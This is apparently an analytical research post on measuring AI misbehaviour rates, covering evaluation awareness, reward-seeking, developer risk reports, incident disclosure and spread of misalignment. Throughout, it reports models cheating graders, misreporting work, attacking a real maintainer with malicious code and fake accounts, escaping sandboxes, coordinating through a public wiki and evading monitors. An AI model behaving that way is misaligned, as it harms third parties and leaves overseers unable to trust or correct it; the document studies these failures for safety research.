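Even if $w$ is known exactly, the bound describes only the unaware runs in the test. Applying it more widely assumes that aware and unaware runs are otherwise alike, which is often doubtful. Suppose half the scenarios offer a strong temptation but look staged, so the model recognises them all as tests and behaves well. The other half are ordinary tasks, which it never recognises as tests and where it misbehaves 4% of the time. The observed rate is 2% and the bound is 4%, which is correct for the ordinary tasks. But if the model would misbehave in 60% of the tempting scenarios when it did not recognise them as tests, its average rate would be 32% if it recognised none of the scenarios.

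A model's awareness of being tested can also make a mitigation look more effective than it is, but only widespread awareness would undermine a very strong result. The anti-scheming training of o3 had a measured efficacy of about 97%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3's remarks about being in a test causally affected its rate of misbehaviour. If the baseline rate is accurate and the runs are otherwise alike, the efficacy on unaware runs would be as low as 50% only if awareness suppressed covert actions in about 94% of the runs after training.

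### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Awareness can also make the observed rate too high. The failure rate in aware runs can't exceed 100%, which gives a lower bound:

$$r_u \ge \frac{R-w}{1-w}$$

This bound is zero or negative whenever $w$ is at least as large as $R$. If the model fails in 2% of runs and is aware of the test in 43% of all runs, every failure could be a response to the test, and the failure rate in unaware runs could be anywhere from 0% to 3.5%.

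Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one run, it described blackmail in its reasoning as the solution to the puzzle. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model can only cheat this way on a benchmark, so the rate of cheating is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary searches.

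### One added line in a honeypot

In November 2026, peralice used a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating, to test how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaves when told that it is being tested. Half of the comparison used the usual prompt, and the other half added one line before it: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating with the usual prompt | Cheating with the added line | Proportional reduction |
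|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79% |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7% |

This is much better evidence about behaviour than a count of remarks, because the task stays the same and only the line changes. But the line both identifies the environment as a test and indicates that the test concerns the model's behaviour. Fable 5.2 might cheat less after any reminder that its behaviour matters, even one that doesn't mention a test. As with inoculation prompts, a control line would help separate these effects.

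The usual prompt may not give an unbiased rate either, since peralice describes the honeypot as very obvious. Suppose the added line makes the model aware in every run, so that $r_a$ is 7%. The rate in unaware runs is then

$$r_u = \frac{R - w\,r_a}{1-w}$$

With $R$ at 34%, this gives an $r_u$ of 34% if the model was never aware under the usual prompt and 54% if it was aware in 43% of runs. The share of aware runs can't be above 71%, because $r_u$ would then exceed 100%. If the tester has a figure for $w$, the paired test can therefore replace the earlier upper bound with an estimate.

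The strength of the evidence that the two models differ depends on the number of runs. With 100 independent runs per condition, the estimate that Fable 5.2's rate fell 23 percentage points further than Fable 5.1's would have a 95% interval of about 6 to 40 points. With 30 runs per condition, the interval would include zero, although Fable 5.2's own drop would probably still be real.

The experiment used only one honeypot. peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier study, so other cues could have weaker effects. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative". The post's title originally called the model paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment.

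Results from other tasks fit the idea that Fable 5.2 behaves better mainly where it recognises a test. On a wider set of honeypots still in development, it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on a task from TerminalBench 4.0, an ordinary coding benchmark, where the grader had exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, the threefold difference on the honeypots overstates how much better Fable 5.2 is in real use, though one coding task is weak evidence for this.

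Fable 5.2's misreported solutions, which at first made correct flags look like grader bugs, could lower the measured rate further if reviewers believe them.

### What the 43% for Mythos 5.2 measures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. According to cheema, the figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

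These figures count only the transcripts in which a model's awareness of being tested was judged to be linked to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of awareness is weak, or that the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher require the link to a concrete choice, and only these count towards the 43%, so the model may well have recognised many more of the tests.

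This is arguably a better value of $w$ for the mixture formula than the share of tests the model recognised. Runs in which awareness had no effect can be grouped with unaware runs, because the model behaved as it would have anyway. If the judge is accurate, the failure rate without the influence of awareness is at most $1/0.57$, or about 1.75, times the observed rate, so awareness hides fewer than half of the failures.

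That would be fairly reassuring, but it depends on a judge's reading of internal activity. Finding a link between awareness and the choice in the readouts is weaker evidence than removing the awareness and seeing the choice change. The choice may also have nothing to do with misbehaviour.

cheema criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This criticism seems right. A model that behaves better in 43% of audits and one that behaves worse in 43% of them would have the same score, but the first would be more dangerous than its audit results suggest and the second less. cheema also argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make even the frequency of awareness unclear.

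### Behaviour that follows the grader

A model may behave well because it expects a reward for doing so, without deciding whether it is in a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can reward hack without reward-seeking if it has learned a simple habit, such as skipping difficult tests, and does not represent a grader at all.

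Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research changed the beliefs of two copies of the same model by training them on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

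For a behaviour $f$, a shorter account by the same team, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where the opposing authority always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. The researchers applied this to two checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, with about 300 samples per condition:

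| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Sampling error alone is about ±7 points for the early gap and ±5 for the late one, so the increase is clear, at least for these checkpoints. A second honesty test showed the same pattern. The method also gave sensible results on models that other researchers had trained to hack. For one based on GPT-OSS-120b, the average gap on a question about coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

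At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the trained copies to well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Someone who had trained only the copy with an honesty-rewarding grader, with no second copy for comparison, would have mistaken part of this reduction for reward-seeking.

For a late checkpoint like this one, a test that visibly rewards honesty could give a failure rate of 9%, while the same task gives 87% when the model holds a different belief. The mixture bound does not rule out such a gap, because if the model believes in every test run that a grader is watching, then $w$ is 1 and the bound is infinite. These models were unfinished, so the gap is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released.

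Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs through training because a model may disbelieve a statement in its prompt or treat it as part of a test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives an example of such disbelief. A late o3 checkpoint received an instruction and a hint that doing the opposite would earn reward. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning if it violated the instruction. In some of those runs, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

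Training on documents may not avoid this problem forever. A reader of the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust their training documents. If they learned to, the measured gap would shrink even if reward-seeking did not.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

A model treated real people as part of a test in a cybersecurity challenge that UK AISI ran in July 2026. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access, and found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. That is a rate of 21%, with an exact interval of 10%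 to 36% if the runs were independent.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. The model had described its targets as simulated, so it may have attacked only because it mistakenly believed they weren't real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the internet was live. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while another system simulated its tools' responses.

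Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although about four edits were enough for it to say, more often than not when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, exact interval 2.5% to 31%).

This is strong evidence that a simple misunderstanding does not explain the attack. It also suggests that what a model says about a test can result from its decision rather than cause it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as a project file that only showed that AI coding tools had been used. They saw no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. If a model tends to call its surroundings simulated once it has decided to attack, then aware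 and unaware runs differ in more than awareness, and comparing them would make awareness look more harmful than it is.

The replay was a simulation, so Mythos 5 may not have believed the edits. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the runs they analysed, but they think it may have improved on earlier Claude models partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour.

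A clean record can't establish that a model behaves well when unaware of being tested if it recognised the test in most runs. Suppose a model never attacks in 25 runs. The 95% upper bound on its attack rate is 11%. If it recognised the test in 20 of those runs, only five show how it behaves when unaware, and the upper bound for those is 45%.

Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. A model that attacks people whenever it believes they are simulated is dangerous if it can be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was.

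### Reducing the effect of awareness

More realistic tests lower $w$ and so tighten the bound. Replayed conversations work well for chat, where GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did real conversations. Serious misbehaviour is harder to test realistically, because obvious opportunities for blackmail or sabotage are rare in ordinary work and so look staged. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that METR, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, noted that synthetic honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

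Realism can also make a test more dangerous. Live internet access made UK AISI's July challenge more like real work, but it also meant Mythos 5 could attack real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Paired cues, like the line in the Fable 5.2 experiment, measure the effect of awareness directly. A tester can easily tell a model that it is being tested, but telling it that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. A single cue may also be too weak. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* compared prompts over about 32,000 runs of six models. Labels that framed a task as an evaluation or as real use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' remarks about tests did, but no individual added clause had a statistically significant effect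 after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment measured refusals, so the effects on cheating could differ.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to find activity associated with test awareness in open-weight models, steer the model towards or away from it, and measure how behaviour changes. A higher failure rate under suppression would suggest that awareness had been hiding failures. But steering can also disturb other behaviour, such as the model's caution, and may leave some awareness in place. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help show whether general disturbance explains the change. Remaining awareness is harder to rule out, because an unchanged failure rate could mean either that awareness had no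 effect or that steering did not remove it.

Training a model not to mention tests seems worse, since the model could stop mentioning them while still being aware of them. Even removing such remarks from the training data may not stop the model from making them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher on the o3 anti-scheming project says the team filtered out examples containing evaluation awareness, but the awareness still increased during a fairly small training run.

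*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, by leaving documents about specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of a model's initial training data. The argument for this is still mostly conceptual. A model could also work out from the situation alone that it is being tested.

In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) suggest making real use look more like a test, the reverse of making tests more realistic. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would then have to behave well in real use too. This could help with a model that hides its misbehaviour from evaluators, but it could backfire with one that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real. Mythos 5 may be such a model, since it attacked targets that it called simulated.

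## What developers publish and how they argue from it

In August 2026, the month UK AISI disclosed Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating comes from the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which bases the overall level of risk on eight claims, none of which is a failure rate. Developers publish failure rates mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and OpenAI now also publishes reports on individual incidents.

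### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

The misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, up to 15 July 2026. It deals only with catastrophic harm and lists eight pathways to it, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes much of Anthropic's argument and disputes parts of it. Anthropic counts a computation inside the model as misaligned if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The misalignment need not be observable, so a run that every grader passes could still contain it, and counting failed runs does not measure it directly.

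Anthropic calls a form of misalignment known if it has reason to think it probably exists. It calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that tests could plausibly miss it. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found would usually count as context-dependent, as would the failures left by an all-or-nothing mitigation with only a few gaps.

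The total risk is a sum over three kinds of misalignment:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_j P_j\,H_j\,U_j$$

For each kind $j$, $P_j$ is the probability that it occurs, $H_j$ the expected harm if it does, and $U_j$ the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Anthropic makes these claims about the three kinds:

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
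| Known | Exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic gives four arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It found none in earlier models, its experiments with deliberately misaligned models suggest that such misalignment would be noticeable, it thinks the actual training was unlikely to produce any, and its alignment tests found none. Anthropic says each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

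Combining the four arguments into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 20% before considering the evidence, and that each argument would wrongly clear a misaligned model one time in five. If these errors are independent, all four arguments would wrongly clear a misaligned model once in 625 times, and the chance of misalignment falls to 0.04%. If there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model can hide its misalignment from all four, the chance of misalignment falls only to about 2.5%, roughly 60 times as high as with independent errors.

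Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence is that the models do poorly in tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, and disguise their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with these capabilities could hide them in a test. The report also discloses that Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which experiments at OpenAI and Google suggest can make misbehaviour harder to see in that reasoning.

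Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and lists as a limitation that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. thezvi considers Anthropic's arguments on this point weak because they rest mostly on past experience. The misalignment could appear when the model is confident that it is not being tested, or when it could gain a lot. Such contexts might make up a tiny share of inputs and still account for most of the danger, so a low average rate of misbehaviour would add little support to this part of the argument.

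Anthropic argues that it would prevent the harm because a model would need many attempts and monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor catches each attempt independently with probability 10%, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one out of 20. But if it always detects one method in ten and never detects the other nine, a model that picks a method at random and keeps to it has a 90% chance of going undetected, however often it tries.

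### Words, numbers and the move to "low"

The report's claims about misalignment use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", but it gives precise figures for capabilities. For example, on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. This difference in precision is understandable, because researchers can count successes on a set of tasks but not forms of misalignment that nobody has found.

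The verbal estimates still make the argument hard to check. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance of preventing the harm, the chance of pervasive misalignment with unprevented harm is 0.4%. If they mean 10% and 50%, it is 5%, more than twelve times as high. Both readings are natural, so two readers could disagree about the risk without noticing that they had read the words differently.

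Anthropic wrote that its claims imply a very low risk from the pathways it covers, but that it rated the risk low rather than very low, out of "an abundance of caution", because uncertainty had increased. thezvi agrees with the rating and notes another reason for it. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor someone plants in a model, as low, so the overall risk can't be lower than that.

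On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured third-party test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases and the UK AISI incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both problems, so they were known misalignment, whose expected harm Anthropic rates as low. That rating concerns catastrophic harm, so the incidents don't refute it, but they show that a developer can know about a tendency for months without knowing where it will do damage.

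Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. If each incident was a single run, the rate is about one in 47,000. But in a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office asks which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs cover, and whether these three incidents were the only ones. The answers could change the rate substantially. If only 1,000 of the runs had live internet access, for example, the rate among runs where such an incident was possible would be 0.3%.

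Outside scrutiny of the report was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its claims but couldn't check the underlying transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

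The August report is easier to criticise than its predecessor because it separates the kinds of misalignment, so a critic can identify a particular claim as weak and work out what follows if it is wrong. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the corresponding section was called "Sabotage", and its first two claims grouped the evidence under prior expectations and the alignment assessment.

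### Reward hacking rates in a system card

System cards do contain rates. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from tests in which the task is impossible, so that a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. Each test uses an ordinary prompt and a prompt that discourages hacking:

| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | Anti-hacking prompt | Efficacy of the prompt |
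|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% | −32% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% | 71% |

These comparisons suggest that Mythos Preview hacks less than Opus 4.6 and responds better to instructions. They also suggest that an instruction can backfire, as one seems to have done with Opus 4.6 on computer use. They don't show what Anthropic's training against reward hacking achieved, because the two models differ in too many ways for Opus 4.6 to serve as the baseline.

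The percentages alone also don't show how precise they are. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is what 40 runs per condition would give. In that case, the two models' rates under the ordinary prompt would come from 15 and 18 hacks, and a standard exact test of the difference would give a p-value of about 0.65. The 95% interval for the prompt's efficacy on Mythos Preview would be −12% to 74%. With 400 independent runs per condition, it would be 33% to 58%. Whether the coding results are good evidence that the prompt works therefore depends on the number of runs, which developers should report with the rate.

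A test made up of impossible tasks also can't show how often a model hacks in ordinary use. If 2% of a customer's tasks were impossible, and the model hacked in 37.5% of those and no others, the customer would see hacking in 0.75% of runs. Both figures are useful, but if a developer publishes only the higher one, readers have to guess how often tasks are impossible in ordinary use.

Published rates can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the numbers for one impossible-tasks test in its May system card for Claude Opus 4. It had published the correct numbers a month earlier in an addendum for Opus 4.1. A dated changelog like the one in the May card shows readers which version of a number an older comparison used. Publishing counts would also help, because readers could then recalculate each percentage.

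### Incident reports at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident-reporting system followed an episode that the company had not disclosed. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents were doing timed web-search tasks and used the wiki to pass each other answers. They also shared ways to escape their sandboxes and built pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end.

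The agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the episode only after the researchers published their report.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in publications such as system cards. It handled the July breach at the AI company Hugging Face as a security incident but saw the wiki posts as another example of misalignment it had already documented. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it needs standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". Documenting properties alone leaves a gap, because reading that a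 model sometimes works around restrictions would not have helped the wiki's moderator work out who was filling the site with posts.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. It sets out which examples OpenAI will report, how disclosure works and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months, so a case can qualify for reporting without being a security breach.

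Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that agents in these cases invented data, concealed errors from the people supervising them and published files online without authorisation. All six cases involved systems still under development. This makes the reports especially useful to other developers, who may be able to test for the same failures before releasing a model.

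The number of reports OpenAI publishes is a poor measure of how much its models misbehave, because OpenAI decides what to report. Twelve reports in the next six months could mean more misbehaviour, more use, better detection or greater openness. A developer may also have reasons to leave some cases out.

Incident reports are best at showing that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens. A rate shows how often it happens. The wiki posts revealed that agents could communicate through a public website, which would matter to anyone who had treated the agents' runs as independent. Counting the posts adds little, because thousands of them came from effectively one event. OpenAI went from incidents to measurement with the long-running model that escaped its sandbox, by building new evaluations from the failures its existing ones had missed.

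Developers could make incident reports more useful by stating how many runs they searched and what share of cases their search catches. "We found this in three runs" is hard to interpret. If the report instead says "we found this in three of 50,000 comparable runs, and our search catches about 80% of such cases", another developer can estimate the rate and compare it with its own.

### Publishing results before and after mitigation

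Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that AI companies should publish safety results from both before and after mitigation. Their subject is dangerous knowledge rather than reward hacking. A test before mitigation shows what a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed, and a test afterwards shows whether the safeguards work. In mid-2025 they found that most companies published only one of the two.

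Bowen and colleagues' case study illustrates why both knowledge and compliance need to be measured. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only about 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. Knowledge scores alone would not distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, and compliance rates alone would not distinguish o1 from Gemini, even though a failure of o1's safeguards would be more dangerous because o1 knows more about hazardous chemistry. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions that the safety filters were unlikely to block.

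The same argument applies to reward hacking. Two models might both hack in 1% of runs, one with a baseline rate of 50% and the other with a baseline of 1.2%. The first model depends much more on its mitigation. If some cue switches the mitigation off, the first model's rate could return to about 50%, while the second's would hardly change. The baseline is a rough guide to how often a model might hack where its mitigation fails.

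The main objection to publishing a baseline is the cost of producing one. A developer usually has a version of the model from before it learned to refuse dangerous requests, but a mitigation that operates throughout reinforcement learning leaves no version trained without it, so getting a true baseline would mean training a frontier model twice. Another objection is that detailed results about dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse them.

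Bowen and colleagues partly address the security concern by proposing that companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds a preset capability threshold. They would also give government institutes access to the unmitigated model. For reward hacking, a developer could reduce the cost by training a smaller pair of models, or by restarting both versions from a late checkpoint. Either would be weaker evidence than a full second run, because a mitigation's efficacy can change with the model and the length of training, but still much better than no baseline, provided the developer states which models the figure comes from.

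### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

Publishing a baseline doesn't help if failures spread from one run to another after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model that starts with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones during use. An unusually ambitious task might lead one copy of the model to adopt a misaligned long-term goal. This could be so rare that no test before release would show it. The copy would then have a reason to recruit other copies to the same goal, through shared code, memory files, altered instructions or the servers that run the model. Misaligned habits could also spread without any plan, because models tend to continue behaviour they see in their context.

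Redwood Research gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. The trait was absurd and easy to notice, so the case is better evidence that traits can spread than that a dangerous trait could spread unnoticed. Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated far more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, support the same limited conclusion.

A simple model shows how spread would affect a published rate. Suppose isolated tests give a failure rate of $r$, and each failing run causes an average of $R$ further runs to fail. Those cause further failures in turn, so when failures are rare and $R$ is below 1, the rate in use is approximately

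$$r(1 + R + R^2 + \cdots) = \frac{r}{1-R}$$

With $R = 0.5$, the rate in use is twice the rate measured in isolated tests, and with $R = 0.9$ it is ten times the measured rate. If $R$ is 1 or more, failures keep multiplying until something stops them, and the measured rate is almost irrelevant. A mitigation that halved $r$ would halve the rate in use, but one that halved $R$ from 0.9 to 0.45 would cut it by more than 80%.

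In its earlier risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued that the spread of context-dependent misalignment is limited mainly because the model isn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out secretly. Redwood Research largely agrees and considers this kind of spread quite unlikely in current models, but expects this limitation to disappear soon.

A developer could also argue that earlier deployments showed no spread, so the next one probably won't either. This is reasonable if the deployments are similar, but each new model is more capable and often has more access to shared systems. The developer could also argue that misaligned copies would try at arbitrary times, mostly when they had no chance of success, so monitors would notice the failed attempts. Redwood Research answers that a copy without a good opportunity might not try at all. If so, the absence of failed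 attempts would show only that no good opportunity had come up.

One of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August report is a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. Redwood Research had recommended a separate entry for spread between ordinary copies, but the report has none. Developers could measure part of the problem now by letting groups of agents share files and memory, making one agent misbehave, and counting how many others follow. This would estimate $R$ for known kinds of misbehaviour, though an estimate for cheating might not apply to a model with a long-term goal of its own.

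### Numerical bounds when the failures are unknown

The risk from a failure that nobody has seen is the hardest to quantify. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit would probably have found any new behaviour that occurred in at least one turn in 35,000. Supporters of such bounds can argue that a numerical bound is easier to criticise than a phrase like "very unlikely", because a reader can check the sample size, question the assumption about the auditor and redo the calculation.

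Critics can reply that such a number draws attention to the wrong failures. In her account of real-world misalignment, Sheahan argues that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. If the worst of them occurs once in ten million turns, a bound of one in 35,000 gives no useful information about it. A small number with a confidence interval could reassure people more than a vague phrase, although it covers less of the danger.

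The dispute is partly about how much of the risk comes from rare failures. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AIs balance the intentions of developers and users reasonably well on the vast majority of inputs. He currently believes that even if this always remained true, the few remaining inputs would put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistently misaligned goals, though he thinks that rare lapses make that outcome considerably more likely. If RohanS is right, average rates of misbehaviour are almost irrelevant to the worst outcomes. On Cotton-Barratt's view they matter more, since consistent misalignment should show up in many contexts unless the model hides it.

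There is a standard way to estimate how much a list of known failures leaves out. Suppose a developer has recorded $N$ failures and sorted them into kinds, and $N_1$ of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

$$P(\text{the next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a developer has recorded 200 failures and 12 kinds appeared only once, about 6% of future failures would be of kinds not yet recorded. This estimate assumes that future failures arise in the same way as past ones and that someone notices them, so it can't cover a model that hides its behaviour. It also doesn't measure severity. Still, it would give the developer some evidence about whether it has found nearly all the kinds.

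Numerical bounds seem worth publishing as long as the claim includes their scope. For example, a developer could report that fewer than one run in 10,000 contains a kind of cheating that its grader can recognise, on tasks like the ones tested. Summarising the same data as "the model is safe in 99.99% of runs" would be misleading. For catastrophic failures that no test has produced, a developer has to rely on an argument like Anthropic's. Giving rough probabilities for each step of the argument would show where people disagree, even if the probabilities were only judgements.

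### A minimum report

A developer could report the remaining misbehaviour for one mitigation in ten short entries. The example below is for Larch 2, an invented coding agent trained with a penalty for reward hacking. Its figures are also invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Why it belongs in the report | Larch 2 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and input mix | The same model can have very different rates per turn and per run, or on different tasks. | One run; tasks drawn at random from the previous month's use |
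| Baseline and residual rates | Efficacy needs both, and each shows a danger that the other hides. | 8.0% (7.4–8.6%) without the penalty and 0.40% (0.27–0.57%) with it; efficacy 95% (93–97%) |
| Contexts and repeats | Repeating a task usually adds less information about the average than trying a new one. | 2,000 tasks, five runs each per version; intraclass correlation 0.1, so about 7,100 effective runs |
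| Worst-context rate | Some customers do nearly all their work in one context. | Database migrations: 3.0% (1.7–4.9%) on 500 fresh tasks |
| Grader error | Missed failures lower the measured rate, and a change in sensitivity distorts efficacy. | People confirmed every flag; the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures from each version, so the corrected residual rate is 0.50% (0.34–0.73%) |
| Training-related cues | Behaviour that seems to be gone can return when an input resembles the training data. | 6.0% (4.1–8.5%) on 500 tasks that began like the training prompts |
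| Test awareness and its effect | A model that behaves better in tests will fail more often in use. | Aware in 20% of runs; a line announcing the test lowered the rate to 0.20%, which implies about 0.45% in unaware runs |
| Use of the test in training | Training or choosing a model on a test tends to make its result too favourable. | Not used for training; an older version helped choose the checkpoint, so all figures come from fresh tasks |
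| Severity | A few serious failures can do more harm than many mild ones. | 3 of the 40 confirmed failures destroyed a user's data, or 0.03% of runs (0.006–0.09%) |
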